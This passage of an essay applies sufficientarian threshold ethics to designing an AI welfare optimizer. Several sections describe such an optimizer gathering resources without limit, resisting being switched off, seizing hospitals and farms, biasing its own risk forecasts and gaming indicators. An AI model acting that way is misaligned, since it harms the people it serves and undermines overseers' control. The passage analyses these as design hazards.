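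With several people and several goods, the order of squaring and adding matters too. One person might be 10 points short on each of three goods, or three people might each be 10 points short on one. Squaring every shortfall separately gives 300 in both cases. Adding up each person's shortfalls before squaring gives 900 in the first case and 300 in the second. Adding first seems better, since someone who is ill, lonely and powerless at once has fewer ways of coping with any of it. Basili and colleagues also measure how far each person is from having enough before they combine the results across people.

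None of these rules makes the chosen plan acceptable. Nussbaum regards conflicts between central capabilities as tragic, meaning that a government wrongs someone whichever way it settles them. One of her examples is poor parents in India who keep their children out of school because they need the children's wages. Kerala removed this conflict by introducing flexible school hours and free midday meals that made up for the lost wages. An AI system should keep recording the shortfall even when no better plan is available yet, because if it recorded its least bad plan as a success, it would have no reason to look for a change like Kerala's.

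### Tiny gains below the threshold and vast gains above it

Absolute priority settles how much shortfalls matter compared with everything else, which a rule for ranking shortfalls leaves open. Bossert and colleagues state it in two parts. If one outcome is better for the people below the threshold, it is better overall. If two outcomes are equally good for those people, the ranking depends on how everyone else fares.

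Knight objects that this demands too much. In his simplest case, the threshold is 100 points, and two people could have either 200 and 99 points or 100 each. Absolute priority requires the second option, which leaves one person 100 points worse off to make the other one point better off. It would still require this if ten people, or ten billion, each stood to lose 100 points. Separate thresholds for each good make such cases more common. With a thousand people and five goods, there are 5,000 thresholds to meet, and a tiny shortfall in any one of them could block a vast gain.

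Absolute priority can also override fairness among people who already have enough. If the threshold is 100 points, it favors giving three people 300, 100 and 100 points over giving them 200, 200 and 99. The favored distribution is about twice as unequal on the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, and it halves what one person has. Sufficientarians can add a principle of equality for people above the threshold, but Knight points out that it would never affect the choice here, because eliminating the one-point shortfall takes priority.

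Roger Crisp replies that only nontrivial benefits to people below the threshold have absolute priority, and that one point out of 100 is trivial. But then some tiny increase must turn a trivial benefit into a nontrivial one. Knight, following Nils Holtug, argues that it is hard to believe this increase could make a benefit that had almost no weight outweigh any gain above the threshold.

A better defence is that the alternatives also have ugly results. If enough small benefits can outweigh any harm, then sparing many people a minor disappointment can outweigh sparing one person excruciating pain. In a well-known example, a man trapped in a television transmitter room is receiving electric shocks, and rescuing him would interrupt the World Cup final for millions of viewers. Most people would rescue him. Knight answers with an airport that wants to replace a shabby terminal. The new building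 would give ten million passengers a year shorter queues and nicer surroundings, but building it would probably cause a handful of serious injuries. Knight thinks the project is justifiable, and that in the transmitter case we are misled by picturing one identifiable victim. But the cases also differ in that the man is certain to suffer, while each construction worker faces only a small risk. People may therefore accept small risks of serious harm for the sake of convenience without accepting certain harm.

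Knight stipulates that the person with 200 points really is better off, but an AI designer has only the system's score to go on. In the sedation example, an enormous gain in the score was the sign that something had gone wrong. If very large apparent gains often come from mistakes in the objective, it makes sense to refuse to accept a shortfall below any threshold in exchange for them, even though a perfectly informed system should sometimes accept the trade. This reply to Knight is less persuasive when people can check the gain. For example, they might be able to confirm that a treatment gives millions of fairly healthy people ten more good years, while leaving one factory worker a point short of enough free time.

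Knight suggests giving benefits below the threshold extra weight but not absolute priority. The size of that weight then needs a justification. If the threshold is 100 and a point below it counts 101 times as much as a point above it, the option with 200 and 99 scores 20,199 and the option with 100 each scores 20,200. The second option therefore ranks higher, which is the result Knight set out to avoid. With any weight below 100, the first option ranks higher.

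A finite weight also has the same problem as a fixed penalty, because a capable optimizer may find a plan that scores high enough on the objective to outweigh any shortfall. The designers could limit this by capping the objective. If pleasure can add at most 100 to the total score, and each point of shortfall subtracts 50, then pleasure can make up for at most two points of shortfall. The system could accept Knight's trade of one point for 100, but it could never trade away somebody's health altogether.

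### Having enough on average and actually having enough

So far the outcome of each plan has been certain. Now suppose that a coin toss decides whether Farid has 10 points of welfare or 30, and the threshold is 20. His expected welfare, the average weighted by probability, is exactly 20. But he has a 50% chance of being 10 points short, so his expected shortfall is 5. The table compares the coin toss with two other plans for him.

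| Plan | Expected welfare | Chance of having enough | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 for certain | 19 | 0% | 1 |
| 10 or 30 on a coin toss | 20 | 50% | 5 |
| 80% chance of 0, 20% chance of 100 | 20 | 20% | 16 |

A threshold on expected welfare rejects the first plan and accepts the other two, including one that will probably leave Farid with nothing. A possible high outcome offsets the probable low one, just as one person's wealth can offset another's poverty in an average across people. Expected shortfall gives the most sensible ranking of the three, since being a single point short is better than either gamble.

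Adler, Bossert and colleagues (2025), in *Ex post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism*, develop a version of sufficientarianism on this basis. They list everything that might happen, with a probability for each possibility, and apply the same threshold to what people would actually have in each one. They then ask whether a ranking of risky plans can satisfy three principles:

- Pareto without risk. When nothing is uncertain, it is better if someone has more and nobody has less.
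- Expected value. Every outcome has a single score, and plans rank by their average score, weighted by probability.
- Absolute priority. To compare two plans, first treat everyone above the threshold as if they were exactly at it. If one plan is then better, it is better overall. What people have above the threshold only breaks ties.

Adler and colleagues prove that no ranking satisfies all three. Suppose one person has between 19 and 20 points, and everyone else has either 21 or 22. At each of the first person's possible levels, the outcome is better if the others have 22, so there is a gap between the two outcomes' scores. Absolute priority means that the slightest gain for the first person outweighs any gain for the others, so both scores at a higher level must exceed both scores at a lower one, and the gaps never overlap. Every gap on the number line contains a fraction, and gaps that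 don't overlap can't share one, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as levels between 19 and 20. There are fewer, so no set of scores can meet all three conditions.

This proof doesn't apply to a computer that stores welfare in whole points, because it needs only a finite number of gaps. But a simpler problem remains if probabilities can be arbitrarily small. Suppose a one-point shortfall subtracts a million from the score, and a guaranteed gain above the threshold adds 10. If the chance of the shortfall is below 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is less than 10, and the system accepts the risk. A larger penalty only lowers the probability at which this happens. A system that averages ordinary numbers will always accept a small enough chance of a shortfall in exchange for some gain, which absolute priority forbids.

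Something has to go, and Adler and colleagues compare several rules that give up different principles.

| Rule | Pareto without risk | Expected value | Absolute priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimize expected shortfall, then use gains above the threshold to break ties | yes | only below the threshold and above it separately | yes |
| Minimize expected shortfall and ignore gains above the threshold | only up to the threshold | yes | yes |
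| Maximize the expected number of people who have enough | no | yes | yes |
| Prioritarianism, which has no threshold and gives extra weight to the worse off | yes | yes | no |

Ignoring gains above the threshold removes the conflict because the others' move from 21 to 22 no longer changes the score. The gaps disappear, and a single number is enough to score every outcome. However, the rule is then indifferent between a world where everyone barely has enough and one where everyone flourishes.

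Both rules based on expected shortfall can choose a plan that gives everyone lower expected welfare. Suppose everyone could have 20 points for certain, or all could face the same gamble, with a 99% chance of 100 points and a 1% chance of 19. The gamble gives each person an expected welfare of 99.19, but absolute priority still requires the certain 20, since the gamble might leave people one point short of the threshold. Adler and colleagues prove that no ranking can both respect absolute priority and always prefer a gamble in which everyone faces the same risk and has higher expected welfare. Knight's objection applies here too, except that the people who lose a large gain are the same people the rule is protecting.

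The expected-shortfall rules also don't account for whether misfortunes happen together. If a hundred people face a 1% chance of all losing everything at once, the expected shortfall is the same as when exactly one of them is certain to lose everything. This is partly because of an axiom that comparisons should not depend on people whom the choice doesn't affect. Adler and colleagues defend the axiom by saying that new evidence that Cleopatra had a miserable life shouldn't change today's policies. Their example is convincing, but many people would think a small chance of losing a whole town is worse than a certain loss of one resident in a hundred. A designer who agrees has to add a separate limit on disasters that strike everyone together.

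### An optimizer that can always be a little surer

No plan brings the chance of a shortfall to exactly zero, because there could be an earthquake or a new disease, or the instruments could be wrong. If the thresholds have absolute priority, any reduction in that chance, however small, outweighs any gain in the objective.

Suppose a system has 100 units to spare and an 8% chance that someone will fall short. Every 10 units it spends on precautions halve that chance, and every unit it spends on pleasure adds a point of pleasure. Under absolute priority, it spends all 100 units on precautions. This brings the chance down to about 1 in 13,000, and nobody gets any pleasure. It would spend any additional units on precautions too.

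Nick Bostrom makes a similar argument in his book *Superintelligence* about an AI told to make exactly one million paperclips. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the book, retells it with ten. Once the AI has apparently made them, it always values becoming more certain of the count over stopping. So even a modest-sounding goal gives it a reason to gather resources without limit. A welfare threshold is also a fixed target, and friendship is much harder to count than paperclips. A system trying to make sure everyone had enough might watch people constantly, stockpile food and medicine far beyond likely need, and resist being switched off, since people might fall short without it.

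The other thresholds would restrain the system somewhat. Constant surveillance, for example, could push people below the autonomy threshold. But the system could still reduce everyone's autonomy to the minimum to make their health slightly more secure.

A finite weight on shortfalls gives the system a reason to stop taking precautions. If a shortfall subtracts 900 points in the example above, the first 10 units spent on precautions save an expected 36 points and the next 10 save 18. Another 10 would save only 9, less than the pleasure they could produce, so the system stops at a 2% chance of a shortfall and uses the other 80 units for pleasure. However, it stops only while some other use of its units would add more to its score. If pleasure stops counting at 50 points and the system acquires another thousand units, it will use 1,050 of its 1,100 units for precautions. So although a cap on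 the objective makes the weighted view safer in one way, it also adds a danger by removing the reason to stop. The extreme case is the rule that ignores all gains above the threshold. It is easy to combine with expected value, but it leaves the system nothing to do except keep reducing the chance of a shortfall.

Gathering resources can also backfire. Seizing power stations would probably provoke resistance, which might leave more people below a threshold than the extra electricity would help, so a system that considered this could decide not to seize them. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, challenges the wider argument that AI systems will seek power because it is useful for many goals. These are reasons to doubt that a system with thresholds would inevitably take over, but they are less reassuring if the system is strong enough to expect no effective resistance.

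*Superintelligence 12* mentions short time horizons and goals that take few resources to achieve as possible ways to make large investments in infrastructure less attractive. Giving everyone enough of every good is not such a goal. A short horizon might help, since a system responsible only for this year has little reason to build for the next century. But it would also have no reason to avoid a plan that ruins people's health next year.

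### Setting a probability that counts as enough

The designers could instead require each person to have at least a 99% chance of reaching each threshold. In the earlier example, the system would first spend 30 units reducing the chance of a shortfall from 8% to 1%, then spend the other 70 on pleasure. A reader's comment on *Superintelligence 12* suggests something similar for the paperclips, with certainty levels of 89 to 95%, but adds that Bostrom considers such limits at length and still thinks the AI would be extremely hard to constrain.

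A probability limit stops endless precautions from taking priority over the objective. It also matches how people treat risk in Knight's airport, where a rule against any chance of injury would prevent nearly all construction. The details of such a limit raise difficulties, some easier to fix than others.

The optimizer will use up whatever risk the limit allows if doing so helps its objective. A 99% requirement gives it no reason to provide 99.5%, and counts a shortfall of one point the same as a shortfall of fifty. The designers could add stricter limits for deeper shortfalls, such as a 99% chance of at least 50 points of health and a 99.99% chance of at least 20. Or they could limit the expected shortfall as well as its probability.

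A 1% risk of missing each threshold also adds up. If a thousand people have 5,000 thresholds between them, the system could comply perfectly and still leave an average of 50 unmet. If the risk recurs independently every year, a person has about a one in three chance of missing a given threshold at least once in 40 years. To have a 99% chance of meeting all 5,000 thresholds at once, with independent risks, the system would have to hold each risk to about 1 in 500,000, which might again require almost endless precautions. A limit on each person's risk also allows a 1% chance that everyone falls short together, so the separate limit on shared disasters is still necessary.

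Someone also has to estimate the probability of meeting each threshold. If the optimizer does this, it has a reason to prefer forecasts that make a plan that uses few resources look safe, and searching through many forecasts will turn up some that underestimate the risk. An independent forecaster would help if the optimizer can't influence it.

A 99% limit also allows plans the designers may not expect, such as taking control of the world's hospitals and farms to give everyone a 99.9999% chance of reaching the thresholds. If that control improves the objective even slightly, the optimizer will still choose the plan. Even without an objective, the limit would give the system no reason to avoid it. Preventing such plans requires a cap on what the system may use, such as a fixed budget of energy, computing time or territory. Designers would then have to keep the budget small enough to be safe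 and large enough to meet the thresholds.

Sometimes no plan within the budget will reach the required probability. If the best available plan gives Farid a 97% chance of having enough, a strict 99% requirement rules out every plan, and the system again needs a rule for ranking plans that fail. Expected squared shortfall is a reasonable choice outside lifeboat cases, because it reflects both how likely Farid is to fall short and by how much.

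## What goes wrong right at the cut-off?

A 99% requirement rejects a plan that gives Farid a 98.9% chance of having enough and accepts one that gives him 99.1%, though he would hardly notice the difference. This is a cliff effect, a large change in evaluation or treatment caused by a tiny difference around a threshold. A threshold can produce very different ratings for two nearly identical outcomes, or lead an institution to treat two nearly identical people very differently. It also gives anyone judged by how many people pass a reason to concentrate on those closest to passing. Fixing one of these problems can leave the others in place.

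### A jump in how an outcome counts

A ranking of outcomes is continuous if it has no jumps. Under Cato and Chung's definition, if outcome A is better than outcome B, then every outcome close enough to A is also better than B, and A is better than every outcome close enough to B.

The headcount rule, which ranks outcomes by how many people have enough, violates continuity. Suppose the threshold for health is 50, and let (50, 0) mean that Lena's health is at 50 and Milo's is at 0. The rule ranks (50, 50) above (50, 0), because two people have enough instead of one. Continuity requires that outcomes very close to (50, 50) also rank above (50, 0). But (49.99, 49.99) ranks below (50, 0), because nobody has enough, and so does (49.9999, 49.9999). A hard constraint has an even bigger jump at the threshold, because it rules out any plan that leaves Lena at 49.99, whatever the plan achieves for everyone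 else.

Cato and Chung think this matters because nobody can measure welfare precisely, and without continuity a small measurement error can reverse a ranking. Suppose the threshold is 50, and one plan leaves a hundred people at 50.5 while another leaves sixty at 70 and forty at 30. The headcount rule ranks the first plan higher, by 100 to 60. If the instrument reads one point too low, everyone in the first plan appears to be at 49.5, and the rule ranks the second higher, by 60 to 0. The same error barely changes the total shortfall, which is now 50 points under the first plan and 840 under the second, so the first still ranks much better on that measure. An optimizer makes the problem worse because it leaves people exactly at a binding threshold, where the headcount is least reliable.

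Continuity alone is a weak safeguard, however. A rule that gives no credit at 49.99, full credit at 50, and partial credit in between is continuous, but a one-point error can distort its verdict as badly as it would with a sharp cut-off. Cato and Chung also note that every rule is formally continuous if welfare comes in a finite number of levels, so any rule passes the test if a computer stores health in whole points. A designer should instead ask how much the verdict can change when a measurement is off by a typical amount.

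### Taking from the worst-off to get someone over the line

The headcount rule would take a point from Hana, who has 10, to lift Gus from 39 to a threshold of 40. Shields calls results like this excessive upward transfers. The objection is that the rule moves benefits from the worst-off to people who are already better off, with no limit on how much it moves.

*Sufficientarianism* (Alcantud, Mariotti and Veneziani, 2022) gives a larger example. On a scale from 0 to 100 with a threshold of 50, the headcount rule ranks an outcome with 62.5 points for one person and 0 for another higher than an outcome with 37.5 and 25. The total is the same in both. The higher-ranked outcome gives the first person all 25 of the second person's points, although 12.5 would have been enough to reach the threshold.

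They also show that a complete and consistent ranking of outcomes must follow the headcount rule if it meets four conditions, none of which looks unreasonable. First, giving people more must never make an outcome worse. Second, comparisons must ignore the levels of people whom the choice doesn't affect. Third, there must be some level such that it is never worth pushing one person below it to raise everyone else above it. Fourth, if one outcome is better than another, it must not become the worse one when a person in it is raised to the top of the scale, whatever happens to that person in the other outcome. The third condition is the protection that a designer wants from a threshold. Alcantud and colleagues trace the rule's tolerance of extreme inequality to the fourth, which allows a tiny gain for one person to justify a large loss for another. That suggests dropping the fourth condition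 and keeping the third, as rules based on shortfalls do.

Those rules work badly in lifeboat cases, where an equal division kills everyone. Cato and Chung therefore examine a mixed rule that adds up the shortfalls, plus a fixed penalty for each person below the threshold. With a threshold of 10, the shortfalls total 17 in (10, 2, 1), where two people are below the threshold, and 5 in (9, 8, 8), where three are. If the penalty is more than 12 points per person, the mixed rule ranks (10, 2, 1) higher, as the headcount rule does, and if it is less than 12, the mixed rule ranks (9, 8, 8) higher.

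A large enough charge therefore saves as many people as possible in any lifeboat. But the charge is also the size of the jump at the threshold, so the rule gets the lifeboat case right only by giving up continuity. Cato and Chung object that someone would be picking the charge just to get the desired answer. They also disagree with each other about what that answer is, since Cato is willing to accept an equal division even when it leaves everyone short.

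### Prospect utilitarianism and its critics

Hun Chung proposed prospect utilitarianism in 2017 to keep the attractions of a threshold without the jump. Like any utilitarian view, the theory adds up everyone's utility. Its distinctive results come from the shape of each person's utility curve. *Prospect Utilitarianism and the Original Position* (Chung 2023) takes this shape from prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people respond to gains and losses. The curve gets steeper as a person rises towards a reference point and flatter as they move further above it. It is also steeper everywhere below the reference point than above it.

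Here is one such curve for a threshold of 50. Below the threshold, a person with x points has a utility of x + x²/50. Above it, they have 100 + (x − 50) − (x − 50)²/100.

| Points | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0 | 12 | 28 | 48 | 72 | 100 | 109 | 121 | 125 |

The last ten points below the threshold add 28 to utility, and the next ten add only 9. There is no jump at the threshold, because someone at 49.99 has a utility of almost exactly 100. The curve also works in the lifeboat case. If three people need 50 units each and only 100 are available, saving two of them gives a total utility of 200, while dividing the units equally gives about 167.

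Davies (2022), in *The Prospects for ‘Prospect Utilitarianism’*, objects that the same curve neglects people who are very badly off. In his example, Josiah is some way below the threshold and Kate will die without treatment. Treatment would bring Kate up to where Josiah is now, or bring Josiah closer to the threshold. Suppose Kate would go from 0 to 20 and Josiah from 20 to 40. On the curve, her gain is worth 28 and his is worth 44, so the treatment goes to Josiah, even though he is already better off and would still be below the threshold.

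Applying the threshold to whole lifetimes creates a similar problem. Davies imagines that 80 years of life is enough, and that a doctor can save either a 60-year-old, who would then live to 80, or a ten-year-old, who would then live only to 30. Each would gain 20 years, but the older patient's years are closer to the threshold, so under the theory the doctor should save the older patient.

Davies also doubts that psychology supports the curve. In prospect theory the reference point is usually what a person has or expects, but Chung sets it at what a person needs to function adequately. If a rich man expects luxury, his utility curve may be steepest just below luxury, in which case maximizing utility would send resources to him. Chung's later paper partly answers this by letting the people who choose the principles of justice also choose the reference points. An AI designer could do the same,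 but the curve would then rest on a judgement about what matters, and the psychological experiments would no longer be evidence for it.

### Does the jump need defending?

Davies argues that sufficientarians can reject continuity in welfare and still accept continuity in general. For instance, two outcomes may contain the same welfare, but people chose their lives in one and had them imposed in the other. A big difference in how we judge the outcomes would then reflect a big difference in autonomy.

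Cato and Chung reply that this is an argument against caring only about welfare, which is a separate question. Someone can care about autonomy and still expect judgements to change gradually as autonomy does. If a theory puts a threshold on autonomy, the jump moves there. They prove that a headcount rule is still discontinuous if it first combines welfare with any number of other goods, as long as the combination is continuous. The AI proposal has a separate threshold for every good, so it has a jump in each one.

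Lasse Nielsen defends the jump differently. He thinks critics rely on "empty numbers", such as 99 and 100 points of nothing in particular. He argues that many of the goods that matter to justice are satiable, meaning a person can have them in full, and that some are goods a person either has or lacks. Cato and Chung answer that satiability explains why a curve goes flat at the threshold, but not why it would jump there. For example, if autonomy rises steadily with income up to some level and then stays constant, it doesn't jump at that level.

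Their answer seems right about goods that come in degrees, such as health, friendship and knowledge, which make up most of the threshold vector. It has less force for goods that people either have or lack, such as the legal right to vote. Nobody can have 99% of that right, so there are no near misses for a rule to leave out when it counts only who has the right and who lacks it.

### Which lines mark a real change?

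Some thresholds do mark a point where life changes abruptly. Davies gives the examples of having slightly too little medicine to save someone and being slightly short of the price of a room for the night. Kahneman and Tversky suggest that if someone needs $60,000 to buy a house, the last few dollars may be worth far more to them than the ones before. In each case, a small difference in resources makes a large difference to welfare, so the threshold should be set on the resource.

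Davies concedes that such cases don't show that thresholds matter in themselves, since anyone who cares about welfare would want to supply the full dose. A designer who uses thresholds as a safeguard can accept that and still have good reason to place them where crossing them makes a real difference to welfare, if such a point exists.

Many official cut-offs are set for convenience. A pass mark of 60%, a body mass index of 18.5 and six years of schooling are round numbers or conventions, and people just below them live much like people just above. One way to test whether a cut-off is more than a convention is to look at places where no institution uses it. If people's lives still change sharply at that level, the threshold reflects a real difference in welfare. If they don't, any sharp change elsewhere probably comes from how institutions treat people on either side.

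### Newborns just under and just over 1,500 grams

Economists have used that reasoning to study medical care for small babies. Doctors classify a newborn who weighs less than 1,500 grams (about 3.3 pounds) as having very low birth weight, and hospitals often use the category to decide who gets extra care. Nothing in a baby's body changes at that weight. Heavier babies are generally more likely to survive, so without the classification, the death rate should fall smoothly as weight rises.

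*Estimating Marginal Returns to Medical Care* (Douglas Almond, Joseph Doyle and colleagues, 2010) compared American babies born weighing just under 1,500 grams with babies just over. In this design, called a regression discontinuity, researchers treat people close to either side of an arbitrary cut-off as comparable and attribute any jump between them to the cut-off. About 5.5% of the babies just above the cut-off died within a year, and the rate was about one percentage point lower just below it, even though those babies were slightly smaller. Hospitals also charged about $4,000 more for the babies just below, compared with an average of about $40,000 just above. The natural reading is that the extra care saved lives, and that some of the babies just above the cut-off who died would have lived if they had weighed a few grams less.

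Barreca, Guldi and colleagues (2011), in *Saving Babies?*, found that the estimates were very sensitive to leaving out babies right at the cut-off. One concern is that staff often round weights, so a baby who weighs 1,497 grams may be recorded as 1,500, just outside the category. If hospitals that round also provide worse care, or serve poorer families, the group just above the line will have more deaths whatever effect the rule has. Three of the same economists later reported, in *Heaping-Induced Bias in Regression-Discontinuity Designs* (2016), that round-number weights were more common among babies with less advantaged mothers.

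Almond and his colleagues replied in *The Role of Hospital Heterogeneity in Measuring Marginal Returns to Medical Care* (2012). The estimated benefit shrank when they left out babies near the cut-off, but it remained large. The effect was concentrated in lower-quality hospitals, where the estimates were similar with or without those babies.

*Early Life Health Interventions and Academic Achievement* (Bharadwaj, Løken and Neilson, 2013) studied the same kind of cut-off in Chile and Norway, and also found that children who received the extra care were less likely to die. Those children later did better at school, by roughly 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations. The size of the American effect is still uncertain, but it is fairly likely that a cut-off chosen for convenience has affected which babies live.

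An optimizer with a hard constraint wouldn't necessarily treat people this way. If it could give Lena just the one point she needs to go from 49 to 50, it would stop there. The sharp difference at the cut-off appears when help comes only in fixed amounts, such as a course of treatment or a place at a school. Suppose the treatment adds ten points, and the system offers it only to people below 50. Lena goes from 49 to 59, while Milo stays at 51. Milo, who was healthier than Lena before the treatment, is now eight points behind her.

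### Pupils just below the pass mark

Suppose a teacher has 30 spare hours, and an hour of tuition raises one pupil's score by one point. The pass mark is 50, and five pupils have scores of 10, 25, 45, 48 and 80. Seven hours bring the pupils with 45 and 48 up to the pass mark. The remaining 23 hours aren't enough for the next pupil, who needs 25. If the school is judged only by its pass rate, it has no reason to tutor the two weakest pupils or the strongest one.

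Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, looked for this pattern in Chicago. The No Child Left Behind Act, which became law in 2002, judged American schools largely by the share of pupils who reached a proficiency standard. Neal and Schanzenbach compared fifth-graders who took the state test in 2002 with those who took it a year earlier, when it mattered much less to schools. They used both groups' third-grade test scores to compare children who had started from similar levels.

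Scores rose in the middle of the distribution but not among the weakest pupils, and the evidence for the strongest was mixed. Results had followed much the same pattern after Chicago introduced a similar system of its own in 1996. Test scores don't show directly how teachers spent their time, and schools may have changed other things. But few explanations other than a shift in teachers' attention would account for gains in the middle and none at the bottom under both reforms. Neal and Schanzenbach conclude that where officials set the standard helps determine which pupils get attention.

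This kind of neglect differs from an upward transfer because nobody has to take anything from the weakest pupils. They miss out on help that goes to others.

The Act required every pupil to be proficient by 2014 and used pass rates to judge schools along the way. That requirement is much closer to the AI proposal than a goal of maximizing passes would be. A rule that everyone must pass gives no reason to neglect anyone, as long as everyone can pass. When not everyone can, the fallback rule decides who gets help, and counting passes favours whoever is nearest the line. An AI system that counted thresholds met whenever it couldn't meet them all would have the same bias.

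### Ways to soften the line

The table shows how much value each of five rules subtracts when a person loses one point, starting from different levels. The threshold is 50, and each rule is scaled so that it subtracts 100 for a fall from 50 to 0. The graded rule has four thresholds, at 20, 30, 40 and 50, and subtracts 25 when a person falls below each one. The last row uses the prospect-utilitarian curve given earlier.

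| Rule | 60 to 59 | 50 to 49 | 35 to 34 | 10 to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Four graded thresholds | 0 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Total shortfall | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Squared shortfall | 0 | 0.04 | 1.24 | 3.24 |
| Curve steepest near the line | 0.81 | 2.98 | 2.38 | 1.38 |

Graded thresholds replace one large drop in value with several smaller ones. A small error at 50 now matters a quarter as much as before, but errors at 20, 30 and 40 also matter. Schools judged this way would have four groups of pupils to favour instead of one. That would spread their attention more widely but still leave out a pupil with 10 points who can't reach 20. The drops are smaller only if each threshold has limited weight. If each had absolute priority over everything above it, there would be four thresholds at which no gain could make up for a tiny loss.

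Squaring the shortfalls reverses the incentive in Chicago, since a point for the weakest pupil is worth far more than a point for one who has nearly passed. But it also almost removes the threshold, because the penalty for losing a point fades to nothing there. Suppose an optimizer gains a point of pleasure for every point of health it gives up. With the weights in the table, it will keep lowering health until the loss from giving up another point equals the gain, which happens at 37.5. Total shortfall does better because its penalty is a steady 2 per point, but it fails as soon as giving up a point of health can yield more than two points of pleasure.

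The curve that is steepest near the line holds people at the threshold more firmly and still leads the AI to save two of the three people in the lifeboat, but it brings back transfers from worse-off to better-off people. Maximizing it would mean taking a point from someone at 10, a loss of 1.38, to raise someone else from 34 to 35, a gain of 2.38.

The curve also allows gains above the threshold to outweigh destitution below it, which thresholds were meant to rule out. If five people go from 50 to 100 and a sixth falls from 50 to 0, the five gain a total of 125 in value on the curve and the sixth loses 100, so total value rises. Making the curve ten times steeper below the threshold would only raise the number of winners required from five to 41.

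A continuous rule can have absolute priority only if it ignores gains above the threshold altogether, as the total-shortfall rule does. Suppose a continuous rule places any value on those gains, so that it prefers (50, 90) to (50, 60). Every outcome close enough to (50, 90) must then also rank above (50, 60), including some in which Lena is slightly below 50. So the rule will accept some shortfall for Lena in exchange for 30 more points for Milo, which absolute priority forbids.

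Reducing help gradually as people's levels rise addresses the cliff in treatment. The system could give each person half the distance between their level and 70, instead of giving ten points to everyone below 50. Lena, at 49, would get 10.5 points and end at 59.5, while Milo, at 51, would get 9.5 and end at 60.5, so he would stay ahead of her. Many governments reduce benefits this way as earnings rise. Since 2021, for example, Britain's Universal Credit has fallen by 55 pence for each extra pound of take-home pay above any exempt amount.

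This method cannot both guarantee everyone the minimum and keep help focused on people who lack enough. Under the half-distance rule, someone who starts at 0 ends at only 35. To bring everyone to at least 50 while withdrawing half a point of help for each point a person has, the system must give 50 points to someone at 0 and smaller amounts to everyone else below 100. It could instead withdraw help point for point and stop at 50, but then a patient who worked hard at her recovery and got from 20 to 40 on her own would end at 50, just as she would have without that effort.

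Designers can combine a hard limit with a smooth penalty above it. Suppose they make the squared-shortfall penalty five times heavier and add a hard limit at 40, preferably at a level below which health deteriorates quickly. This design allows some trade-offs between 40 and 50 but none below 40. An optimizer that gains one point of pleasure for each point of health given up now stops at 47.5, far enough above the hard limit that small errors rarely matter. If someone invents a drug that raises the gain to five points of pleasure, the penalty alone would let health fall to 37.5, but the hard limit stops it at 40. Everyone then ends up exactly at the hard limit, however, so a small measurement error can again decide whether a plan passes.

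## Can every threshold be met while people still fare badly?

Suppose an AI system passes every check. Each person measures at or above each threshold, with a margin wide enough to rule out luck. People's lives could still be bad, for any of four reasons:

- The thresholds are low, and the system gives nobody more than they require.
- An indicator has gone up, but the good it stands in for has not.
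- Something that matters has no threshold, and the system has sacrificed it.
- The system has changed people so that what they have now counts as enough.

These are all forms of minimal compliance: meeting a threshold as measured while providing no more than it requires, or less than its designers meant it to secure. Some minimal compliance is gaming, which means acting on the measurement instead of the thing it measures, as when a student steals the answers to an exam. But low thresholds and missing goods cause harm even without gaming, because a system that follows its instructions exactly, with perfect instruments, will still hold people at the minimum and use up whatever its designers forgot to list. Misleading indicators and changes to people can come from gaming or from ordinary optimization. Designers need to know which they are facing, because detecting gaming won't prevent harms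 that arise without it.

### When the minimum is all that people get

In the earlier example, the optimizer started with 100 unspent units and gave each good with a binding threshold only the minimum. But many real people already have more than the minimum of something. Suppose a woman starts with 25 points each of pleasure, health, relationships and autonomy, and her true welfare is again the sum of the square roots, which is 20. A system that maximizes pleasure, with thresholds of 10 for the other three goods, moves her to 70 points of pleasure and 10 of each of the others. Her welfare falls to 17.9, even though every threshold is met.

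Extra resources don't necessarily fix this. If the system also gives her 20 more units, it puts them into pleasure and she ends up at (90, 10, 10, 10), with a welfare of 19.0.

Designers could instead set each person's threshold at their current level wherever that is higher than the general one. The woman then gets all 20 new units as pleasure and keeps her current levels of the other goods, which gives her a welfare of 21.7. The best use of 120 units would give 21.9, so this rule achieves most of the possible gain without anyone having to know how much of each good is enough.

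However, the rule also protects everything that the best-off people have. If the woman's neighbour has 5 points of health and the only spare resources are in her surplus, the system can't help him. A reasonable exception would let the system lower one person towards a threshold to bring another person up to one, but never to raise its own score. The rule still wouldn't help people who aren't born yet, because they have no current level to protect, and they may never get more than the general threshold. A safety margin raises what people receive, but only by the size of the margin.

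### Better records and better lives

In the 1990s Colombia began using a poverty score to decide who could get subsidized health insurance. Interviewers asked households about their housing, utilities, schooling and family members, and a formula turned the answers into a score from 0, for the poorest, to 100. People in towns qualified if they scored 47 or less. Officials had the same kind of reason to move people below this cutoff as an optimizer has to move them above a welfare threshold.

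*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) examines the records of about 18 million people whom interviewers scored between 1994 and 2003. Until 1998, there was no clear jump in the number of people at the cut-off score of 47. Local officials learned the scoring formula sometime after July 1997, and from 1998 far more people scored just under the cut-off than just over it. In one municipality, the records show about 45,000 people interviewed on a single day, all with a score of 31. The paper also flags some 415,000 people whose answers were suspiciously similar to those of others from the same place and month. Of these, 97% scored below the cut-off, compared with half of the people in a 1993 national survey.

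Household surveys that did not affect anyone's insurance show no jump at 47, so a real change in poverty probably doesn't explain the jump. The jump was also larger where elections for mayor were closer, but only in the six months before a vote. Camacho and Conover estimate that about three million people had their scores changed, a third of the number who should have qualified. Changing the scores made nobody less poor, although some who gained insurance may well have needed it.

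Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang (2017) found a similar pattern in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*. In 2004 China gave each province ceilings for several kinds of accidental death, and exceeding them hurt officials' chances of promotion. In every category, reported deaths show a sharp break at the ceiling. Reported deaths fell more in provinces that also gave municipal officials safety incentives, but this is weak evidence that lives were saved, because officials had a reason to underreport deaths.

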